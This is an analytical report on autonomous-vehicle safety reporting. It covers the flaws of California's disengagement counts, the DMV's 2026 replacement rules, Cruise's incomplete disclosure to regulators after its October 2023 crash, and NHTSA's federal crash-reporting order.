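Publishing both counts throughout would have been more useful than publishing either alone. The larger count showed that the system was immature, since it averaged less than half a mile between disengagements, while the smaller count came closer to measuring danger.

### The pressure on safety drivers

Apple's first count looked bad partly because the company told its drivers to be careful. A company that lets its cars attempt every construction zone would report fewer takeovers, even though its testing is more dangerous. Koopman, the safety specialist who reviewed Uber's report, has objected to disengagement counts because they reward companies whose drivers intervene less. A driver who waits an extra second to see whether the car will brake might avoid a disengagement, or might hit a pedestrian. The Tempe crash had shown the danger of a driver not taking over in time.

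There is no public evidence that a company told its drivers to take over less often to improve its figures. The objection is about the incentive to do so, which was probably real because investors and journalists read the rankings every year.

Companies' discretion over which takeovers to report made the counts unreliable, but it also weakened the incentive for drivers to hesitate before taking over. If a company excludes precautionary takeovers, its drivers can be as cautious as they like without hurting its figures. A rule that counted every takeover would be much easier to audit, but it would put more pressure on drivers to hesitate. A takeover count that avoids both problems is difficult to design, which is a good reason to prefer measures that don't depend on the driver.

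### Planned tests and zero miles

Some companies labeled their disengagements in ways that made it unclear what the count included. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) sorted the early disengagements by how they began. Cruise and the parts maker Bosch had described all of theirs as planned tests.

An engineer who deliberately provokes a handover learns something about the handover, but little about how often the car fails unexpectedly. If a report lists only planned tests, the company may have had no unplanned takeovers, left them out, or used "planned test" loosely for any takeover during a test drive. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, and readers can't tell from the label which one applies. The DMV's 2025 draft would instead have excluded expected disengagements in planned tests and required companies to report the rest.

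Tesla reported no disengagements because it reported no test miles. According to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026), the company had recorded no autonomous test driving on California's public roads for six years in a row. Tesla's customers used its driver assistance in the state throughout that period, but the reports excluded any system below Level 3, so they don't show how often Tesla drivers had to step in.

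The reports were informative about Tesla's plans, however. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had repeatedly said that the company was months away from launching a driverless robotaxi service in California. Goytia used the state's records to show that Tesla made no progress in 2025 towards the permits it would need. Compulsory reporting let outsiders compare a company's public claims with what it had told a regulator, without relying on anyone's definition of a disengagement.

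### One disengagement in 50,000 miles

Even if every company had counted disengagements the same way, many of the rankings would have been based on too few of them to be reliable. AutoX, a robotaxi developer, ranked first in 2021 after reporting one disengagement in about 50,000 miles, and a second would have halved its average miles per disengagement.

A standard way to measure this uncertainty is to assume that disengagements happen independently at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. Let *μ* be the number AutoX should have expected over its 50,000 miles, given the true quality of its system. A 95% interval for *μ* leaves out the values that would make the actual result too surprising. At the upper end, the chance of seeing one disengagement or none is only 2.5%:

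e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ*) = 0.025, which gives *μ* ≈ 5.57.

At the lower end, the chance of seeing at least one is only 2.5%:

1 − e^(−*μ*) = 0.025, which gives *μ* ≈ 0.025.

Dividing 50,000 miles by these values gives a range from about one disengagement per 9,000 miles to about one per 2 million. AutoX's result could have come from a system somewhat worse than Waymo's in 2018 or from one more than 100 times better. The uncertainty was wider than this range because developers keep changing their software and routes during the year, and because the calculation assumes AutoX's count was accurate.

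Larger fleets produced better estimates, though not always good enough to rank the companies. In 2020 Waymo reported 29,945 miles per disengagement, based on 21 disengagements, and Cruise reported 28,520, based on 27. The same method gives a range of about 20,000 to 48,000 miles for Waymo and 20,000 to 43,000 for Cruise, so Waymo's 5% lead was no evidence that its cars were better.

The following year Cruise appeared to be far ahead, with about 42,000 miles per disengagement against Waymo's 8,000. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, since Waymo had nearly 300 disengagements. Waymo's expansion of testing in San Francisco might explain it, because the company had warned when it published its 2018 figures that new territory would bring more disengagements. The two companies may also have applied the definition of a disengagement differently.

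Cruise had a fivefold lead over Waymo in the 2021 table, but California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, while Waymo went on to run a large commercial service. The lead was therefore poor grounds for trusting Cruise more than Waymo. Disengagement rates may still have some predictive value, since this comparison covers only two companies and the suspension concerned Cruise's dealings with regulators as well as its driving.

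In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a press release on the last annual reports, the California DMV warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### The most advanced cars leave the data

The reports covered only testing. A company with a deployment permit, which allows it to offer a service to the public, did not have to report disengagements from driving under that permit. The companies whose cars had the most contact with the public could therefore drop out of the data as they expanded.

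The annual totals became misleading because they excluded commercial miles. In the year to November 2023, companies reported 9,068,861 autonomous test miles, of which 3,267,792 were driverless, according to The Robot Report. The next year the total fell to 4,498,066, and driverless miles fell by 83% to 552,895, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's suspension accounts for part of the fall, but Waymo was expanding its paid service in the same period.

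A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required companies to report disengagements during both testing and deployment, starting in July 2025. It evidently didn't take effect, since the DMV still described deployed cars as exempt in February 2026. Even if it had, disengagement counts would have fit driverless cars badly, because they are designed around a human driver taking over. A driverless car in difficulty might instead stop, request advice from a remote worker, or wait for someone to come and drive it away.

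By the end, the rankings mostly compared companies that had not yet launched a driverless service at scale. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, warned about the launch of Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber, citing a fall in Nuro's average miles per disengagement from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop justifies asking Nuro what happened, but the figures alone don't show whether worse software, harder routes, more cautious drivers or broader counting caused it.

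### What researchers learned from the reports

Researchers learned more from the descriptions of causes than from the rankings. In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) examined the reports from 2014 to 2017. They compared how often each company's cars disengaged, how far the cars drove before a failure, and what triggered it. They described the data as fragmented and used it partly to identify shortcomings in the regulations.

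Banerjee and colleagues studied roughly the same years, using data on 144 cars that drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. They traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what the car should do. This finding was useful at a time when the cars still had many ordinary hardware and software faults. They also concluded that test drivers had to be as alert as people driving ordinary cars, which is hard for someone who has nothing to do for most of the trip.

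The 64% covers only reported disengagements, though, so the companies that reported most freely had the most influence on it. In 2016, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements, according to IEEE Spectrum. Waymo drove more than 95% of the miles but reported fewer than 5% of the disengagements. The other eight together averaged at most about 14 miles per disengagement. A pooled list of causes therefore gives little information about what went wrong in Waymo's cars.

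The same problem makes it difficult to link disengagements to harm. None of the disengagements reported for 2016 resulted in an accident, but the reports do not contain enough detail to show whether the drivers intervened in time or most of the situations were never dangerous.

The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the disengagement reports to draw up an initial list of the factors that cause automated driving to fail, and used state and federal crash reports to identify the situations that lead to crashes. This division seems sensible because a description such as "the car failed to detect a lane closure" adds a kind of failure to the list even if the company left out 100 similar events, whereas a rate is accurate only if the count is.

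### How the DMV came to drop the metric

The DMV first tried to fix the reports. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.7* (2025) would have replaced the annual reports with monthly ones and defined a disengagement much more broadly. The new definition would have included any deactivation that a driver aboard considered appropriate, as well as cases in which the car left autonomous mode to avoid exceeding its operating limits or brought itself to a safe stop. Companies would have had to choose each cause from a fixed list and name the software version in use. The draft would have removed most of their discretion over what to count, but it would also have recorded nearly every precaution a driver took.

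The industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports, according to the California DMV's final statement of reasons. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure. The DMV accepted this argument and abolished disengagement reporting, saying it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

In its explanation, the DMV misdescribed the reporting rule it was abolishing. It said the old rule "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safe operation. Google had left out thousands of routine disengagements on that basis, and Apple had cut its count to 28 on an even narrower one. The DMV's description fits its own abandoned 2025 draft much better than the rule companies had been reporting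 under.

The Google and Apple cases suggest that the reports were hard to interpret because companies decided which deactivations to leave out. Narrowing the definition to exclude routine events would be the obvious remedy if companies had reported every deactivation, but it does not solve this problem and might make it worse.

### What replaced it

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and the new monthly reporting began 120 days later, on 26 August. The replacements differ in how much they leave to the company:

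| Replacement | What it covers | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably | Whether there was a malfunction, and whether the driver was responding to it |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and needs a person on the scene or a remote driver to drive it | When to stop trying other remedies and have a person drive |
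| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Very little about the count; its software identifies the object that triggered the braking |
| Miles travelled | Autonomous miles, reported monthly | Very little |
| Safety case | A description of the argument and evidence that the car is acceptably safe | Most of the content, including which standards and methods to apply |
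| Targeted restrictions | Limits on a fleet's size, area, hours or operating conditions | Nothing about the decision, though it supplies the data for lifting a restriction |

System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements, and companies had lobbied for the switch. The final draft of the rules, California DMV's *Express Terms*, closes one old loophole by barring a company from omitting a failure because a simulation predicted a harmless outcome. But the company itself decides whether a failure occurred, and the new measure drops the old rule's second category, takeovers required for safe operation.

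This could matter in a case like Uber's crash in Tempe. No sensor had broken, and the software was working as Uber had built it when it failed to predict Herzberg's path. If an attentive driver had braked in time, the old rule would clearly have covered the takeover, because safe operation required it. Under the new rule, Uber might have argued that the system had not malfunctioned. The DMV could reject that argument because the definition includes degraded performance, but only if it learned about the takeover.

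Reporting hard braking requires much less judgement, because a computer can apply the thresholds to the car's own records. It also doesn't pressure drivers to delay a takeover. However, the DMV narrowed the requirement during the rulemaking. The first draft covered all public roads, but the final version excludes roads with speed limits below 35 mph, including many city streets where cars mix with pedestrians and cyclists. The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. It also wanted to avoid misleading the public by counting harmless manoeuvres.

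It also dropped a requirement to explain what caused each braking event, which the companies would have had to do by hand. They must still report the type of object that triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object". This should help to distinguish braking for a real object, such as a child, from braking for nothing. But if the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report may well list a pedestrian.

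Outsiders have a better chance of checking immobilizations, because people see a robotaxi blocking a street. The reports must give the time and place, how long the car was stuck, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. Fire crews and transit agencies can compare these entries with their own records. But the definition apparently excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves off after advice from a remote worker, because nobody had to drive it.

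The rules bring commercial fleets back into part of the data. According to the DMV's February 2026 summary of the planned requirements, companies have to report mileage, immobilizations and system failures from deployed cars as well as test cars. The summary lists hard braking, the measure that leaves companies the least discretion, as a requirement for testing only, so the public will not learn how often California's commercial robotaxis brake hard.

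The safety case requires much more than a VSSA does. A company applying to test without a driver must describe its evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the case and may refuse the permit. But the company doesn't have to submit all of its evidence, and trade-secret law may keep much of the description from the public. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies submit material changes within ten business days. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the approach "preserves the self-certification model".

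Some of the new information starts with police officers or the public rather than the company. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand details of any incident, including one it hears about from the public, and can restrict a fleet immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It lifts the restriction if it is satisfied with the data the company submits on how it fixed the problem.

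## Cruise and the incomplete account of its October 2023 crash

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. Three weeks earlier, one of the company's robotaxis had run over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not mention it that day to the DMV, NHTSA or the state utilities commission, which licenses passenger services. It also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

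Much of the evidence comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), commissioned the investigation, and Cruise (2024) published the report with a partly redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

### Two impacts and a second movement

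At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman crossed 5th Street at Market Street against the signal and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and the driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before it hit her, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped.

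The car then moved off again. Cruise's software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but pull over after a less serious side collision. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which locates objects with laser pulses, had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and treated the crash as a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the software didn't recognize this because of an error in its map. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

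Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking, so Cruise had a poor defence for dragging her, even though it had a good one for the collision.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video, which ended before the car moved again. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and executives focused on correcting them. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not yet know that this was false, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path.

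At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a channel with 77 employees. A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discussed it at 6 a.m. At 6:28 staff received a link to the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging and had been available for four hours. Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered correcting the company's public statement. They left it unchanged because, one participant recalled, they thought editing it would damage their credibility.

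Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and kept showing them a clip that ended at impact. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter, who had heard about the dragging from a San Francisco politician, asked Cruise about it. Cruise chose not to respond, and *Forbes* published the story the next day.

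### What each agency heard

Cruise briefed officials separately on 3 October, often with different staff:

| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Morning, by video call | Played the video over a poor connection; did not mention the dragging | Shown in the meeting, with interruptions |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m., by video call | The video cut out before the dragging; nobody mentioned it | Received at 1:40 p.m. that day |
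| DMV and Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m., partly in person | Did not mention it; the two sides dispute what the video showed | Received on 13 October |
| Utilities commission | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Did not mention it; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Received on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m., by video call | The video played properly; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Shown several times in the meeting |

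According to notes from Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff expected questions and planned to play the video and answer whatever NHTSA asked. At least two people at the meeting recalled Cruise's presenter saying that moving a car with someone trapped under it would be the worst thing to do. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody added that Cruise's car had already moved with the pedestrian under it.

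NHTSA's crash reporting order also required a written report within a day, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. Cruise's policy required approval from the same deputy general counsel who had named the biggest issue that morning. Edits to the draft changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The ten-day report repeated this account and listed "no updates", several days after *Forbes* had published the story. Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October, while NHTSA dates it to 11 October.

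### Cruise's explanation and the regulators' answer

Cruise said it had meant to disclose the dragging by showing the full video, but the presenter's internet connection kept failing and the staff waited for questions that never came. Quinn Emanuel largely accepted this and found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators. Its best evidence was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and answered the city officials' questions, which would have been foolish if the company were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

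Other evidence fits less well. One Cruise employee at the DMV meeting agreed with the DMV that the full video had not played, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Employees also recalled colleagues saying afterwards that they were lucky the DMV had missed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators. According to SFist (2024), the utilities commission turned down a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent investigation and relied on the report Cruise had paid for.

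Around noon on 3 October, engineers showed Cruise's leaders, including the vice president responsible for government affairs, a chart of the car's second movement. Nobody called NHTSA or the DMV back to tell them about the dragging. A bad connection might explain why officials missed it earlier, but not why Cruise didn't tell them later. Quinn Emanuel therefore considered the dispute over the video "beside the point", and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

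The regulators answered that Cruise had a duty to describe the dragging. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV maintained that the footage it saw had ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) set out a stricter standard, under which a company can mislead the commission by omitting essential facts, even without intending to.

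Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. It also makes the omission difficult to treat as a technical mishap, but it leaves open who decided what, because the prosecutors' announcement does not identify an employee who had that intent and companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

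Habit may partly explain the omission. A Cruise lawyer drafted an explanation for staff saying that the NHTSA reports were meant to notify the agency of a crash, and that leaving out the rest was consistent with "our usual practice". NHTSA's *Consent Order* lends some support to this. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four more that needed extra detail about the incident and the automated driving system, all from low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

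### What it cost

Three agencies penalized Cruise over about five months. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) reported that the utilities commission approved its settlement on 20 June 2024. The commission charged Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full account. Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA's penalty followed in September. *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report* (Shepardson, 2024) dated the criminal fine to 14 November.

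| Date | Consequence | Amount or terms | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends the commercial and driverless testing permits | No set end | Crash and omission |
| By 27 October 2023 | Cruise pauses driverless service everywhere | Testing with safety drivers continues | Crash and omission |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall | 950 driving systems | Crash |
| November 2023 | Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigns | | Crash and omission |
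| By January 2024 | Eleven employees connected with the briefings have left | | Omission |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces layoffs | 24% of staff | Loss of business after the suspension |
| By June 2024 | Settlement with the injured woman | $8 million | Crash |
| 20 June 2024 | Utilities commission settlement | $112,500 and new reports | Omission |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA consent order | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Omission |
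| 14 November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000, a compliance programme and annual reports for three years | Omission |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | | Commercial |

The three penalties for the omission total $2,112,500, about a quarter of the amount SFist reported the woman received. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it ended the company's driverless service in its main market.

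The DMV gave two grounds for suspending the commercial permit, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The crash alone might have been enough for a suspension, but the omission probably made the response harsher. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department, and a week later Cruise's political consultant relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious about the video.

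The omission also mattered for safety. On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the problem. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The robotaxis stayed on California's streets for three more weeks. For the first ten days of that period, the DMV lacked the full video it needed to make its own decision.

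GM said it was ending the robotaxi business because of the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. No regulator ordered GM to end the business. The crash and Cruise's handling of it probably contributed to the decision, because more than a year without normal driverless service must have made expansion look more expensive.

The new reporting duties were more demanding than the fines. Braga (2024), in *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*, reported that Cruise had to send collision reports to the commission and NHTSA at the same time, and report monthly on cars that stopped in a fallback state and blocked traffic. NHTSA also required reports every 90 days on mileage by zip code, software updates, traffic violations and the benchmarks Cruise used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. GM ended the robotaxi programme less than three months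 later, so these duties produced little information.

### Which legal duties exposed the gap

The required written report to NHTSA mattered most. Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what appeared on the screen on 3 October, and Quinn Emanuel could not settle the question. But anyone could find the omission in the written report by comparing it with the instruction to describe "post-crash details". NHTSA's penalty and the criminal charge are both based on it, even though NHTSA had received the full video about an hour before Cruise filed the report.

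A company can plausibly miss something in a report due within a day, but Cruise also had a duty to update its report, and by the tenth day it had known about the dragging for a week. It did not describe the dragging until 3 November, after GM pressed it and its chief legal officer asked for a complete account. One of Cruise's lawyers had still thought this unnecessary because the recall notice would cover it.

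Cruise briefed regulators separately, which made its incomplete account hard to sustain. NHTSA had the video and spoke to the DMV, and the utilities commission learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed. If Cruise had answered to only one agency, the omission might have gone undiscovered until someone sued.

Officials no longer had to rely on Cruise's summaries once they could see the footage, but they had to insist on the right version. Cruise had clips of 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds. When the DMV asked for the full recording, Cruise first showed it nine minutes of footage from six cameras but left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the movement most clearly. DMV officials demanded the 45-second version and got it that day.

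Cruise was then penalized for its incomplete account under laws against false or misleading statements. The utilities commission had an easier case because it did not need to prove intent, but its fine was very small. The criminal charge required intent, and Cruise could be prosecuted if it broke its agreement with prosecutors.

California's own written reporting requirements had a gap. The DMV's collision form includes a narrative section, but Cruise interpreted the form as applying only to cars driving under a testing permit. The robotaxi was operating under a commercial permit, so Cruise sent the DMV only an insurance form. Under this interpretation, a company had to give the state a fuller account of a minor crash during testing than of a severe crash in a public service.

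### What Cruise had published voluntarily

Cruise's 2022 safety report said its goal was to "responsibly deploy the world's most advanced driverless vehicle service". GM's annual report for that year promised that safety would be "the gating metric" as Cruise expanded, supported by a safety management system. Neither statement specified what result would make Cruise stop. When its engineers raised that question on 3 October, two executives settled it in a meeting, citing the fleet's overall record. NHTSA later demanded benchmarks, missing from both statements, that would require Cruise to cut back.

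Cruise also had a written playbook for serious incidents. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive", and the company disbanded its crisis team within a day. An outsider could have confirmed that the playbook existed but not that staff would follow it. Less than two months before the crash, the utilities commission had found that Cruise met its requirements and had approved an expansion of the company's service (*Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service*, 2023).

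On the day of the suspension, Cruise finally acknowledged the dragging in a blog post. It called the crash its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, a figure that doesn't measure how its cars behave after hitting someone. Cruise also claimed that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, "including the full video". The utilities commission, which had not received that video until 19 October, called the claim misleading and made it a separate charge against Cruise. Cruise later took the post down.

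## Compulsory federal crash reports since 2021

The Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued on 29 June 2021, required Cruise to send the agency a written report on its October 2023 crash. Before the order, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news stories, the police or companies that chose to contact it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Carmakers already filed quarterly reports on deaths and injuries in cases where someone had alleged a defect, but these reports did not identify cars with automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

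### Which crashes a company must report

The order applies only to companies NHTSA names. NHTSA named 108 at first, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and the list had 106 by 2026. It includes carmakers, robotaxi operators, software developers and chipmakers such as Nvidia. Car owners and dealers do not have to report. Unlike the self-assessment guidance and California's disengagement rules, the order covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as ADS, so Tesla has to report crashes involving its Autopilot.

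A company has to report only if a crash meets several conditions, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out in their current form:

- The crash happened on a public road in the United States and caused, or allegedly caused, damage or injury. A car that touched nothing still counts if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.
- The automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, or someone had tried to switch it on. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back one second earlier.
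- The company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified it.

The reporting deadline depends on how serious the crash was. A company must report within five days of receiving notice if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user (roughly, anyone outside a car or truck, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist). The same deadline applies to an ADS crash that leaves any vehicle needing a tow. Companies must report many lesser ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month, but they don't have to report minor crashes in Level 2 cars.

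The form covers the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle collided with, how it was moving beforehand, whether police investigated, the worst injury alleged and what data exist. It also has a narrative field for what happened before, during and after the crash. A company that lacks an answer at the deadline must say why and file what it has. If it later receives materially new information on any of nine listed fields, it must update a five-day report by the 15th of the next month, but it does not have to look for that information.

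A company may claim confidentiality for three fields: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. It must bracket the words in the narrative that it considers confidential and send NHTSA a supporting letter. The words stay hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, which protects privacy but makes it harder for outsiders to match a report to police records.

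A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was about 1% of the maximum in force at the time of its crash.

### What the amendments changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The main differences between the other versions come from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the 2025 text:

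| | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, then an update on day 10 | 1 day, then an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved in almost any way | 1 day if involved in almost any way | 5 days, if a vehicle struck the person |
| Air bag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for ADS; no report for Level 2 |
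| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, however small the damage | Monthly, however small the damage | Monthly, but some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less are exempt |
| Month with no crashes | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |
| Several companies involved | Each reports | Each reports | Usually one reports |

Walters and Watkins (2023) write in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the 2023 version addressed industry concerns. The 2025 version went much further. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed that the deadline was not worth the trouble, because it often took several days to begin its own follow-up and companies usually called immediately about the worst crashes.

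More time could make a first report more accurate, but NHTSA no longer gets the automatic ten-day update, which gave it a second signed account to compare with the first. Companies now update a report only when they receive new information. A company that leaves out a fact it already knows could argue that it has nothing new to report, although its first report would still be incomplete.

### One dented bumper under three sets of rules

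Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light when a human driver rolls into it from behind, causing $600 of damage. Nobody is hurt, and both vehicles drive away. One company built the robotaxi, another developed its software, and both hear about the crash.

Under the 2021 and 2023 versions, both companies would have filed a report by the 15th of the next month, so the same dent could have appeared twice in the public data. Under the 2025 version neither has to file. The damage is below $1,000, another vehicle was involved, and the robotaxi did not strike anything. Small changes to the facts bring the duty back, or remove it in less obvious cases:

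| Change to the example | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monthly | Monthly | No report |
| The repair will cost $1,200 | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| The robotaxi rolled into the other car | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| The robotaxi needs a tow | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| A Level 2 car replaces the robotaxi and needs a tow | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| A cyclist, unhurt, rides into the stopped robotaxi | 1 day | 1 day | Probably no report |

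The exemption seems sensible for a robotaxi dented while stopped at a red light, since that crash reveals little about its software. It also covers a moving robotaxi that brakes hard for a shadow and gets hit from behind, provided the damage is small. Several such crashes could reveal a defect before one of them injures someone. In May 2026, NHTSA acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but it judged from thousands of reports that "fender benders" were less likely to yield useful findings. The company also estimates the damage itself, which matters most when repairs cost about $1,000.

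### From report to recall

NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 alleged Level 2 crashes between mid-June and the end of 2025. NHTSA says its contacts with companies helped open seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls from June 2025 to July 2026. It does not name the investigations or recalls, so outsiders can't tell from these totals how much the crash reports contributed. Individual cases give a better idea.

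Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, provides a fairly clear example of the order working as intended. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after learning of two crashes in which Zoox test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. The order required prompt reports of both crashes because they involved motorcyclists. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to change the software, and NHTSA closed the case. Either crash alone might have looked like the motorcyclist's fault, so the reports were most useful together.

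NHTSA drew on more than compulsory crash reports when it began investigating Waymo in May 2024. Its initial list of 22 incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked cars, which the order required Waymo to report, and apparent traffic violations without a collision, which Waymo did not have to report. A year later, Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis after it had already updated their software, and NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025.

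The order contributed little to the discovery that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. No bus or child had been hit, so the order had not required a report. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 because of a media report and video from Atlanta, and the school district in Austin, Texas, then supplied evidence of many more violations. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December.

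NHTSA's investigations of Tesla relied on the compulsory crash reports to varying degrees. When the agency opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, it listed 11 crashes at emergency scenes since 2018, nearly all of them from before the order. That investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. In October 2024, four reports filed under the order, including one about a pedestrian's death, prompted NHTSA to investigate how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, coped with sun glare, fog and dust. When it began investigating Full Self-Driving for running red lights a year later, it had more complaints from owners than crash reports.

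The order therefore seems good at revealing patterns among collisions, especially when NHTSA can group similar ones from several cities. It is much weaker at revealing dangerous driving before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful.

### Cars that block ambulances

The order mostly does not cover driverless cars' interference with emergency crews. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of such interference, Claims Journal reported in *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month.

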